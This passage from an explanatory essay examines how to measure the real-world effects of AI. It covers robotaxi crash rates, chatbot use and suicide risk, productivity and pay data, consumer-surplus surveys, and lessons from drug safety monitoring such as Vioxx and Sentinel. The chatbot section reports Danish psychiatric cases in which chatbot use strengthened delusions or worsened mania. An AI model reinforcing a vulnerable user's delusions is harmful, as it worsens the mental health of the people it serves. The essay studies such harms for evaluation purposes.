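Together, the two studies are good evidence that AI Consult improved notes and probably decisions, but they do not establish that patients were healthier. A clinic could still reasonably adopt it, because the AI cost about four cents per patient and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. A newer model might also do better than GPT-4o, which is out of date.

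### Driverless cars

Nobody has randomly assigned journeys to driverless cars, so their effect on safety has to be estimated by comparing crash rates. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. They had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the estimated 58 for human drivers over the same distance.

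The human benchmark is an estimate of how many crashes people would have had over the same distance, and it depends on several choices.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers depends partly on how it allows for unreported crashes. Robotaxi companies must report every crash with an alleged injury, but people fail to report about 32% of their injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure. Without that correction, the human benchmark would be about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be smaller but still large, at 74%.

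Crash comparisons also depend on which roads are included. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix, so comparing San Francisco's robotaxis with a national average could be very misleading. Waymo gives more weight to human crashes in the areas where its cars drive most, and it leaves out freeways. It lacks the data to adjust for time of day, although driving late at night is more dangerous. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The results therefore provide little evidence of how the cars would perform on icy country lanes.

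The benchmark also includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and old cars, though old cars don't seem to explain much of the difference. In an insurance study that Waymo cites, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than recent models. Robotaxis have empty seats between rides, which may prevent some injuries, but crashes in which an airbag opened were also 82% less frequent, and those don't depend on whether anyone is inside.

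Whether robotaxis make their passengers safer depends on how those passengers would otherwise have travelled. Someone who would have taken a train gains less than someone who would have driven home drunk. A report in New York rated robotaxis worse than the city's existing for-hire vehicles. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, rejects that conclusion. The dispute is hard to settle because, according to Waymo, there are no public data on crashes and mileage for taxis and ride-hailing across a wide range of outcomes.

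The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read descriptions of driverless crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the results for about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024:

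| Area | Injury crashes, according to Waymo | Police-reportable crashes, according to IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| All areas studied | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |

The two columns measure different things, which may explain the large gap in San Francisco. IIHS included crashes that only damaged property, covered an earlier period and had only 64 driverless Waymo crashes across four cities. When it looked only at injury crashes in all four, it found 81% fewer, almost exactly Waymo's figure. Because the two analyses used different methods, their agreement is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile in these cities than human drivers do.

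Fatal crashes are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars have fewer of them than human drivers do. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, uses a rough human rate of one fatal crash per 100 million miles and estimates that Waymo would need to drive about 300 million miles without one to prove that its rate is lower. At the human rate, the distance Waymo had covered by June would produce about 2.7 fatal crashes on average, and there would be about a 7% chance of having none. Small numbers can also make a local result look too good. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have been expected to have only about two over the same distance there.

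Crash records also leave out some harms. In *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, Yarin and Anand (2026), who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, argue that a ride can go badly wrong without the car hitting anything. If a robotaxi stranded a passenger somewhere dangerous at night, for example, these figures would not include it.

### Chatbots and suicide

The effects of consumer chatbots are the hardest to measure, because chatbot use is rarely recorded in health records and there is no obvious benchmark. The most serious concern is suicide. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week.

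This figure describes what people wrote, and OpenAI did not know what most of them did next. Among any 800 million people, some will consider suicide in a given week, with or without a chatbot. But the estimate shows how many people at risk the chatbot could help or harm, so there is good reason to find out which it does.

Psychiatric records come closer to measuring an outcome. Reiter's *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* describes a study in which Olsen and colleagues (2026) examined mentions of chatbots in Danish psychiatric notes from September 2022 to June 2025. They found 38 cases in which chatbot use had done harm, for example by strengthening a delusion or worsening mania. These were fewer than 0.1% of the service's patients.

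The true number could be much higher, since a case was counted only if the patient mentioned the chatbot and the clinician wrote it down. It could also be lower, because someone who is becoming delusional may find support for the delusion in a newspaper or a song without a chatbot. The notes are also poor evidence of benefits, because if a chatbot persuades someone to call a friend instead of taking an overdose, there may be no hospital visit to record.

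National suicide statistics include everyone, but they suffer from the same dilution as national surveys of life satisfaction. About 48,000 people a year die by suicide in the United States. Suppose that 30% of people use chatbots, that they account for 30% of these deaths, and that chatbots change their risk by 1%:

change in deaths = 48,000 × 0.30 × 0.01 = 144

chance variation in one year's total = √48,000 ≈ 219

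If chatbots caused or prevented 144 deaths a year, that would matter a great deal, but the effect would be smaller than the ordinary chance variation in the annual total. Comparing two years makes the problem worse because both totals vary. The difference between them would have to exceed about 600 deaths to stand out from chance, so chatbots would have to change their users' risk by more than 4%. Even a difference that large could have another cause, such as a recession or a change in access to guns.

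With people's consent, researchers could link chatbot accounts to hospital and death records and compare users with similar non-users. This would be most useful for detecting large effects on small groups. For example, suppose that half of 100,000 people who have recently left psychiatric care use a chatbot every day. If 2 in 1,000 would normally die by suicide within a year, there should be about 100 deaths in each half. If daily use raised the risk by 50%, there would be about 150 deaths among users and 100 among the others. Chance would typically shift the difference by about 16 deaths, so a difference of 50 would be clear in the linked records, though it would be too small to detect in the national total.

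Linked records could also show whether hospital visits for self-harm, which are much more common than suicides, rose or fell after a company changed its chatbot. They could reveal benefits as well as harms, because a group with fewer deaths than expected would show up as clearly as a group with more.

Even if researchers could link the records of every American, an average effect of 1% would be 144 deaths among about 14,400 users who died, and chance variation alone would be 120. Selection bias could easily be larger than the effect. A comparison would be much more convincing if the company had first given a new safety feature to a random half of its users.

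IHI, an American non-profit that works to improve health care, says in *AI Monitoring* that checking whether patients benefit means linking an AI's predictions to later clinical events, and that most health systems lack the staff and money to do this comprehensively. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, describe tracking health outcomes after release as a long-term ideal in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, and warn that separate data systems may limit it.

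## What do productivity, pay and consumer value show?

Health and crash records mostly cover cases where something goes badly wrong. Much of what AI companies promise is more ordinary, such as faster work, higher incomes and useful help at little or no cost. Economic data can test these promises, but whether a country produces more, who receives the income and how much users value the product are separate questions.

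Productivity, pay and consumer value don't always rise together. Suppose a law firm uses AI to draft 20% more contracts with the same staff and sells them all at the usual price. Its productivity rises, but if salaries stay the same, the extra income goes to the firm's owners. If clients instead start drafting simple contracts themselves with a free chatbot, they may be delighted even though the firm's output falls.

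### What GDP counts

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year, measured mostly by their prices. A free assistant has no price, so GDP leaves out most of its value to users. Suppose a woman used to pay an accountant $100 to check her tax return and now gets equally good help from a free chatbot. She is $100 better off, but GDP does not rise. It falls by $100 if she saves the money and stays the same if she spends it at a local restaurant.

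Spending on building AI counts towards GDP whether or not anyone benefits from the result. If a company builds a $10 billion data centre, the construction work and the engineers' wages add to GDP even if nobody uses the building. Imported equipment is an exception because, as Roytburg (2026) explains in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, an imported server is added as investment but subtracted again as an import. If $6 billion of the $10 billion went on foreign servers, the project would add only $4 billion. American net imports of the large computers used for AI rose from about $50 billion in 2023 to $450 billion a year by the summer of 2026, so the investment boom has raised GDP by much less than the amount spent.

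### Productivity and labour's share in late 2026

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It is a better guide to living standards than GDP, which also grows when people work longer. In the third quarter of 2026, American businesses outside farming produced 2.1% more per hour than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that productivity growth has averaged 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019.

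Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about three years into the faster period. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the gains came largely from older kinds of automation, cost-cutting and investment. But in March 2026, Imas argued in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that newly revised official data were starting to show an effect of AI.

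A rough calculation shows why the data cannot settle this. Suppose AI helps with 5% of all working hours and makes those hours 20% more productive:

gain in productivity = 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1%

If this gain were spread over three years, it would add about 0.3 percentage points a year. That would be a substantial benefit, but the Bureau recently revised its estimate of one quarter's growth by about twice as much, from 1.4% to 2.1%.

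Labour's share is the part of income that goes to workers as pay and benefits. In the third quarter it was 53.0% for businesses outside farming, the lowest since the series began in 1947. By a different measure, which covers the whole economy, pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), this year is on track to be the only one since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

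Labour's share of income can fall while pay rises. If a firm's income rises from $100 million to $120 million and its wage bill from $60 million to $66 million, labour's share drops from 60% to 55% although the workers earn 10% more. A similar but smaller change happened in the United States over the past year, when hourly pay and benefits rose by 1.0% after inflation, about half as fast as productivity.

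AI is also only one possible cause of the decline. GDN Online lists weaker trade unions and the move of factory jobs abroad among the forces that have lowered labour's share for decades. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a post on the New York Federal Reserve's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, found that the latest fall resembled earlier ones in the two respects it tested, the economic cycle and the movement of activity between industries. Richard Audoly, one of the researchers, told S&P Global (2026) that the share seemed to be falling in all industries. Such a broad fall is hard to attribute mainly to AI, because some of those industries barely use it.

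### Danish workers who use chatbots

Researchers can estimate AI's effect more accurately if they know which workers use it. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are useful, including marketing, teaching and software development. They linked the answers to monthly official records of earnings and hours up to December 2024. Chatbot users earned more than non-users, but this was already true before ChatGPT launched. The researchers therefore compared how each group's earnings changed after the launch, a method called difference-in-differences.

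They found no effect on earnings or hours, and their margins of error ruled out average effects larger than 2%. Consistent with the records, 98% of users said that chatbots had not changed their earnings. *Large Language Models Small Labor Market Effects*, another version of the paper, reports the same result for intensive users, people who reported large gains from AI, and early-career jobs.

This is strong evidence against a large early effect on pay, but it does not rule out a modest one. A gain of 1.5% could have gone undetected, and it would be worth $900 a year to someone who earns $60,000. The records also stop at the end of 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since then.

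The only clear change was that chatbot users switched occupations more often, frequently to IT support or office work. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other Danish workers' earnings. But people often change occupations because the new one pays better, so AI may not have caused the faster growth.

### How time saved can leave pay unchanged

Nearly one in five Danish users said they saved more than an hour on each day they used a chatbot, but even this group earned no more as a result. Most users (85%) said they used the saved time for other tasks at work.

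Imagine a translation agency with ten salaried employees, each of whom saves two hours a week with AI. If an hour of their work is worth $30, the saving comes to $600 a week, and it could go to several different people:

- If the employees translate more documents and the agency sells them at the usual price, its owners gain.
- If rival agencies have the same AI and compete on price, customers gain.
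- If the employees spend the time correcting the AI's mistakes or sitting in meetings, perhaps nobody gains.
- If they take longer lunches, they gain free time, but payroll records still show a full working week.

Their pay is the same in all four cases. It would rise if other employers offered these translators more money, but a cheap tool that every translator can use does not make any of them harder to replace. So unchanged pay is poor evidence that AI has produced nothing, but it does show that a company cannot convert hours saved into dollars and call the total a benefit to workers.

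The agency could also decide not to replace the next translator who leaves. A graduate who would have got the job would then lose out, but a comparison of employees who do and don't use AI would not include that graduate.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for this kind of loss in the records of ADP, an American payroll company. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over.

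Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

Employment of young people in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. In data up to July 2025, the gap was 15%.

Total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9%, so the 19% gap does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left. Base pay hardly changed, so a study of wages alone would have missed the drop in hiring. There was no comparable gap between exposed and other jobs among experienced workers, which counts against explanations such as a general slump in software. But young people depend most on new openings, so any slowdown in hiring would hurt them more.

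The researchers present these as early descriptive facts, not estimates of what AI caused. Some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. Adjusting for education changes the result most. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth, but the gap was 9 points after adjusting for how many workers in each occupation had been to college. With further adjustments for interest rates and remote work, the gap was 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19 points behind to 3 points ahead. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers were looking for.

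Higher interest rates are another possible explanation, since they discourage hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that rates affect employment in general but poorly explain why entry-level hiring fell disproportionately. Their August paper adds that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, however, calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found that earnings rose in American occupations more exposed to AI, with little or no effect on unemployment. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard also saw early-career employment fall in exposed occupations, but firms that had adopted AI were not driving the decline.

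The Danish result is the most serious challenge because the Danish data show who adopted AI and the ADP records don't. But comparing adopters with other firms would miss an effect on both. An employer that has not yet bought any AI may still stop hiring juniors because it expects to need fewer of them. The Danish records also end 18 months before the American ones, and the American gap grew during those 18 months. Young Americans seem to be finding fewer openings in exposed jobs, and AI is a plausible cause, but the evidence does not yet show how much of the gap is due to AI.

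### What people would accept to give up AI

Pay and employment data don't measure the benefit people get from using AI for personal tasks, such as planning a holiday or understanding a letter from the hospital. Economists measure this benefit as consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. They can estimate it by asking people how much money they would accept to give up the product for a month. A subscriber who gets $50 of value a month and pays $20 should accept $30, because they would also save the fee.

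Suppose that five users of a free assistant would accept $2, $5, $10, $40 and $443:

mean = (2 + 5 + 10 + 40 + 443) ÷ 5 = $100

median = $10

A million users like these would have a consumer surplus of $100 million a month, or $1.2 billion a year. Almost 90% of it would go to the one user in five who demanded $443 to give up the assistant for a month. Most of the others would give it up for a small sum.

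People find it hard to name such a price, so researchers usually offer each person one randomly chosen amount and record whether they accept. Among the five users above, 40% would refuse $20 and 20% would refuse $100. With enough people and enough different offers, researchers can work out both the mean and the median from these shares.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, used this method in March 2026 with 1,908 American users of generative AI. They asked whether people would give up all such tools for a month in return for an amount between $1 and $500. The mean value was $124.50 and the median about $11:

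$124.50 × 115.33 million users × 12 months = $172 billion a year

By July the estimate had reached $183 billion, 58% more than a year earlier, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*. It rose after March because the number of users grew, while the value per user fell slightly. The total equals about 0.6% of American GDP, and most of it is missing from the official figures. Collis and Brynjolfsson had estimated a consumer surplus of $97 billion for 2024, compared with about $7 billion of American revenue for four large AI providers, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025).

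These totals are uncertain. The choice was hypothetical, so nobody lost a chatbot or received any money. The respondents came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and may be keener on technology than most people. About 12% of them refused even $500. Counting each of those people at $500 adds 0.12 × $500 = $60 to the mean, which is nearly half of it. The total is too low if they really would need thousands of dollars, but too high if some of them were just dismissing an imaginary offer.

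Valuing benefits in money can also give too much weight to the rich, because someone short of cash will accept less money to give up the same help. In this survey, though, income was only weakly related to people's answers.

The same group of economists has proposed adding consumer surplus to the national accounts, in a measure called GDP-B (the B stands for benefits). According to slides by Collis, counting the consumer surplus from Facebook alone would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth from 2004 to 2017, though Facebook also gives the best reason to doubt the method.

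### Paid to leave Facebook, and happier

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked more than 2,700 American Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The payment offers were real. The median answer was about $100, and the mean was higher. On the usual reasoning, losing Facebook for a month should have made the typical user about $100 worse off.

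The researchers then randomly chose some of those willing to leave Facebook for about $100 or less, and paid them to leave. After four weeks, people who had left were slightly happier, more satisfied with their lives and less anxious than the control group, with an overall improvement of about 0.09 standard deviations. They had spent more time with friends and family. Many continued to use Facebook less once the payments stopped, and they asked for less money to give it up again.

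One explanation is that people misjudged how Facebook affected them. Part of the $100 may have reflected the difficulty of breaking a habit rather than the benefit of using Facebook. Valuations fell after the break, which supports this explanation, since by then people had recently lived both with and without Facebook. Valuations of AI assistants could have the same problem, because people also use them out of habit.

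Defenders of the method can reply that happiness isn't the only thing people have reason to value. People who left Facebook also knew less about current events, and a questionnaire about mood and life satisfaction would not record this as a loss. Similarly, a man who uses a chatbot to understand his mother's cancer treatment may become more anxious as he learns how serious her illness is, and still be right to refuse $500 to stop using it. On a purely hedonistic view the chatbot has harmed him, but on desire-satisfaction and objective-list theories it may have helped him a great deal.

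This reply is a good reason not to automatically trust wellbeing scores over people's choices. But the dollar figures are still hard to trust, because someone who values being informed and someone who can't stop scrolling may both ask for $100 to quit. Asking people again after a break, as Allcott and colleagues did, helps distinguish the two. Researchers could do the same in trials that pay people to give up AI assistants.

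### Products that users wish did not exist

Consumer surplus has another weakness, even when people know exactly what is good for them. Researchers usually ask how much money one person would accept to give up a product while everyone else keeps it. If being the only one without the product is unpleasant, people will demand money to give it up even if it has made all of them worse off.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) tested this with American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. On average, students wanted about $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks and $47 to leave Instagram if other students stayed. But they were willing to pay about $28 to leave TikTok and $10 to leave Instagram if other students left too. The standard method would record TikTok as a benefit of $59 per user, although the average user would have paid for everyone on campus to stop using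 it. The researchers call this a product market trap.

AI could create similar traps wherever people compete. Suppose the 100 people applying for ten equally good jobs all use AI to polish their letters, and anyone who stopped would cut their chance of a job from 10% to 6%. If each applicant values a job at $10,000, each would want 0.04 × $10,000 = $400 to give up AI. That adds up to $40,000 of consumer surplus, even though the applicants would have won the same ten jobs between them without AI.

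Many uses of AI, such as asking a chatbot for a recipe, involve no such competition. But almost half of the people in the 2026 survey used AI for work, where they may need it partly because their colleagues have it. The survey asked only about giving up AI individually. Researchers could estimate how much of the $183 billion reflects this pressure by also asking people how much money they would accept to give up AI for a month if everyone in their workplace did the same.

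## What does the monitoring of medicines after approval teach?

Medical regulators have spent decades monitoring products that millions of people already use, which they call pharmacovigilance. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* that AI needs its own version. The methods have found dangers that earlier trials missed. They are much less useful for proving that a product benefits people, because a drug's maker normally has to prove that before selling it.

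### What trials before approval miss

Trials before approval generally include no more than 3,000 people, according to Balendran and colleagues. Suppose a new drug causes liver failure in one of every 10,000 people who take it. If 3,000 people take it in trials, the chance that none of them has liver failure is:

(1 − 1/10,000)^3,000 ≈ 0.74

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one of every 10,000 people who take it. The trials before approval would probably find no cases. If ten million people later took the drug, about 1,000 of them would have liver failure.

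Most trials also end too soon to reveal slow effects, such as a cancer that takes ten years to develop. And they often exclude people who are very old, have several illnesses or take other medicines, so they can miss harmful combinations. When the FDA reviewed Paxlovid, a treatment for COVID-19, it estimated that more than half of eligible patients might be taking another medicine that could interact badly with it, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025). Most could safely pause or reduce the other medicine, but only if their doctor knew about the problem, so the FDA required a prominent warning on the label.

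AgencyIQ's *Policy and promises* reports that the FDA now normally requires one main trial instead of two. Monitoring after approval may therefore matter more.

### From a report to a change in the label

In the United States, monitoring has five main steps:

1. Someone reports a suspected side effect. Patients, doctors and manufacturers can all do this. A good report gives the dose, the dates, any other medicines and what happened when the patient stopped taking the drug. The FDA has been receiving about 6 million reports a year on everything from vaccines to pet food, and in March 2026 it launched a system that publishes them in real time instead of quarterly.
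2. Analysts look for a signal, meaning an event that people report unusually often with one drug. FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* (2026) includes allergic reactions to certain batches of Alyglo, an antibody treatment.
3. Researchers check the signal in the medical records of people who did and did not take the drug. This is active surveillance, because nobody has to send in a report.
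4. If the reports and records cannot answer the question, the FDA can order the manufacturer to study it. It can demand a clinical trial only if a study without one would not be enough.
5. The FDA may then change the label, restrict the drug's use or, in rare cases, remove it from the market, as *Five years of safety profile of bevacizumab* describes.

A single report can start the process. One described a baby whose blood sugar fell dangerously low during treatment with nadolol, a type of drug called a beta-blocker. The FDA used insurance records to find out how many children took beta-blockers and how often this happened to them, then approved new warnings. Monitoring can also show that a rule is no longer needed. An FDA programme required proof of regular blood tests from patients taking clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia. The FDA ended the programme in 2025 after examining records of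 how people used the drug and what happened to them.

### The proportional reporting ratio

Analysts cannot read millions of reports one by one, so they use statistics to decide which drugs to examine first. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which Britain's medicines regulator uses, according to *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset*. It compares how large a share of a drug's reports mention a particular event with the share for all other drugs:

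| | Reports of the event | Reports of other events | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug in question | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 500 | d = 99,500 | 100,000 |

PRR = [a/(a+b)] ÷ [c/(c+d)] = (20/1,000) ÷ (500/100,000) = 0.02 ÷ 0.005 = 4

The event's share of reports is four times as large for this drug as for other drugs. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.6 to 6.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The comparison has to be with other drugs because the databases include only people who took a drug (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026, *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*).

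*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* explains that the reports leave out everyone who took the drug without any trouble. A ratio of 4 therefore does not mean that the drug makes the event four times as likely. The ratio would be 4 whether the twenty reports came from 10,000 users, which would be alarming, or from 10 million, which might not be. It also depends on what else people report. If the same drug had another 1,000 reports of nausea, the event's share would fall from 2% to about 1% and the ratio from 4 to 2, although the drug would be no safer.

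Most side effects never reach a regulator. *Reported drug spectrum and disproportionality signals for malignant neoplasm progression in FAERS* cites an estimate that people report only 5% to 10% of serious events. At that rate, 20 reports would represent 200 to 400 cases, but scaling up a particular count this way is unreliable because people report some events far more readily than others.

Publicity changes reporting too. Suppose a newspaper covers the drug in the table, and people become four times as likely to report the event if they have taken it. The 20 reports become 80:

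PRR = (80/1,060) ÷ (500/100,000) ≈ 15

The ratio has almost quadrupled even though no more patients have been harmed. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events associated with selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor antidepressants* warns about this effect, known as notoriety bias, and mentions that people may report suicidality especially readily. Reports can also surge just after a drug's launch and then decline, according to *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs*.

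Reporting ratios are still useful for deciding what to investigate. One comparison of 15 pairs of drugs and side effects found that higher ratios tended to go with higher risks in observational studies. But *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* notes that the researchers chose pairs that already had good evidence of harm, so the ratios may be less reliable for an unfamiliar problem.

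### Vioxx

Spontaneous reports work best for rare and distinctive events. If a healthy young woman's liver fails a week after she starts a new drug, her doctor will probably suspect the drug. A heart attack in an elderly man with arthritis is much less surprising, so the harm from Vioxx was hard to see.

Vioxx (rofecoxib) was an arthritis painkiller that the American company Merck sold from 1999. It was meant to be gentler on the stomach than older painkillers. The VIGOR trial compared it with one of these, naproxen, and recorded 20 heart attacks in the Vioxx group and 4 in a naproxen group of the same size. The article that announced the results in November 2000 left out three of the 20. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), an editorial in the journal that had published the article, revealed that at least two of the article's authors had known about the missing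 heart attacks more than four months before publication.

Even the incomplete figures showed four times as many heart attacks with Vioxx as with naproxen. But the trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. The article presented the result as a benefit of naproxen. Naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks to explain the fivefold difference in the complete figures, but observational studies suggested that it prevented about 14%, according to *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004).

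The same paper pooled the randomised trials of Vioxx in the order their results became available. By the end of 2000, the trials included 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the risk of a heart attack with Vioxx was 2.3 times as high as with the alternatives (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). The researchers concluded that Vioxx should have come off the market several years earlier. Neither Merck nor the regulators had kept a running total of the evidence.

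The FDA's only significant action was to make Merck add precautions about heart risks to the package insert in April 2002, according to *Failing the Public Health*, a critical article from 2004. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004 because of a trial designed to test whether the drug prevented bowel polyps. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues report in *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial* that 46 of 1,287 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo. After accounting for how long patients were followed, the risk was 1.92 times as high on Vioxx (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11).

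In the polyp trial, the extra risk became apparent only after 18 months. The trial may have had too few events to show an earlier difference, or Vioxx may have been safe for short periods. The pooled trials support the first explanation, since they gave little sign that the risk depended on how long a trial lasted.

Meanwhile, David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues studied the records of Kaiser Permanente, a large health care provider in California. In *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005), they found that the odds of serious heart disease were 1.59 times as high for people taking Vioxx as for people taking celecoxib, a similar drug. At high doses of Vioxx the odds were 3.58 times as high, but that estimate was based on only ten cases among high-dose users.

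They also estimated the damage to the whole country. They took the relative risks from the two Merck trials, which were 5 for high doses and 2 for standard ones, and noted that 17.6% of American prescriptions were for high doses. Among similar patients who did not take Vioxx, between 7.9 and 12.4 in 1,000 had a heart attack each year. Using the lower rate:

extra cases per 1,000 patients a year = 7.9 × (0.176 × 4 + 0.824 × 1) ≈ 12

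With the higher rate, there would be about 19. Americans filled nearly 107 million prescriptions, and the researchers estimated that these led to 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease, many of them fatal.

The total depends heavily on the relative risks. If Graham and colleagues had used those from their own study of Kaiser patients (3.58 and 1.47), the same calculation would have given about 48,000 to 77,000 cases. Even that many would be a disaster, and spontaneous reports were poorly suited to revealing it because each case looked like an ordinary heart attack.

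Many possible harms of AI assistants are like heart attacks in this respect. Loneliness, depression and poor exam results are common without AI, so an assistant could make them somewhat more common without anyone having a reason to file a report.

### What Sentinel changed

In 2007, partly because of Vioxx, Congress told the FDA to set up active surveillance. The resulting system, Sentinel, mainly uses health insurance claims. Insurers and other partners arrange their records in a common format, so the FDA can run the same analysis on all of them. By April 2024 the system covered 128.7 million people whose records were still growing, compared with about 6 million in the Kaiser study.

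Enough people took Vioxx for researchers to detect a large increase in heart attacks. If 10 in 1,000 people normally have a heart attack each year, researchers could reliably detect a doubling by comparing about 2,400 patient-years on the drug with 2,400 off it. Graham's estimate implies that Americans accumulated more than 2,400 patient-years on Vioxx every day. With a system like Sentinel, the FDA could have used routine records to check the suspicion raised by VIGOR, though it would still have needed to account for differences between people who took Vioxx and people who didn't.

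According to minutes in the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), Sentinel has completed 784 analyses since 2016 and contributed to 12 label changes and one withdrawal. Some other analyses were useful because they found nothing wrong. For example, a study of serious infections among people taking ustekinumab for Crohn's disease led the FDA to conclude that it did not need to act.

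Sentinel has not replaced spontaneous reports. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real-World Evidence to Inform Decision-Making* cites a review of more than 2,400 safety signals from 1986 to 2019, of which only 2.9% came from epidemiological data. In most of those cases, researchers were checking a suspicion that had arisen elsewhere. The FDA now also searches Sentinel for unexpected problems, but by the end of 2024 it had investigated only two alerts from these searches and closed both without a full evaluation.

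There are also many questions Sentinel can't answer. Between 2016 and 2021 the FDA judged it insufficient for 197 of 330 safety concerns, according to a presentation by the Sentinel System (2024). The Sentinel Operations Center lists the reasons for more recent failures. Insurance claims often lack clinical details such as laboratory results, and many patients do not stay in the data long enough for a slow-developing disease like cancer to appear. Sentinel also can't identify who takes medicines bought without a prescription. Insurance claims can't identify users of consumer chatbots either, since using a chatbot creates no claim.

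### Why these systems find harm more easily than benefit

A spontaneous report describes something bad that happened. If a drug prevents a woman's heart attack, she cannot report it because she does not know she would have had one. A regulator could invite people to report benefits too, but would mostly learn who was pleased with their treatment.

Active surveillance can in principle reveal benefits, because it compares people who took a drug with people who didn't. The FDA has used health records to study how well vaccines work. In December 2025, it told drug companies that its new guide to such studies could apply to effectiveness as well as safety.

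But selection bias is usually a bigger problem for studying a drug's intended benefits than its unexpected harms. Doctors choose patients who seem likely to benefit, whereas an unforeseen side effect cannot influence the choice. Observational studies of hormone therapy, for example, were badly wrong about a hoped-for benefit. Similarly, it may be easier to find out from records whether companion chatbots disturb people's sleep than whether they relieve loneliness.

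Regulators can mostly live with this weakness because manufacturers must show a benefit before approval, usually in randomised trials. That evidence can also be wrong. According to Prime Therapeutics' *Trending Topics & Drug Approvals* (2026), in January 2026 the FDA asked the maker of Tavneos, a drug for inflamed blood vessels approved in 2021, to withdraw it. The agency's concerns included how staff had reclassified the results of nine of the 331 patients in the main trial. Still, the FDA could re-examine a trial that compared the drug with a placebo or another treatment, whereas today's general-purpose assistants were released without such a trial.

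### Makena

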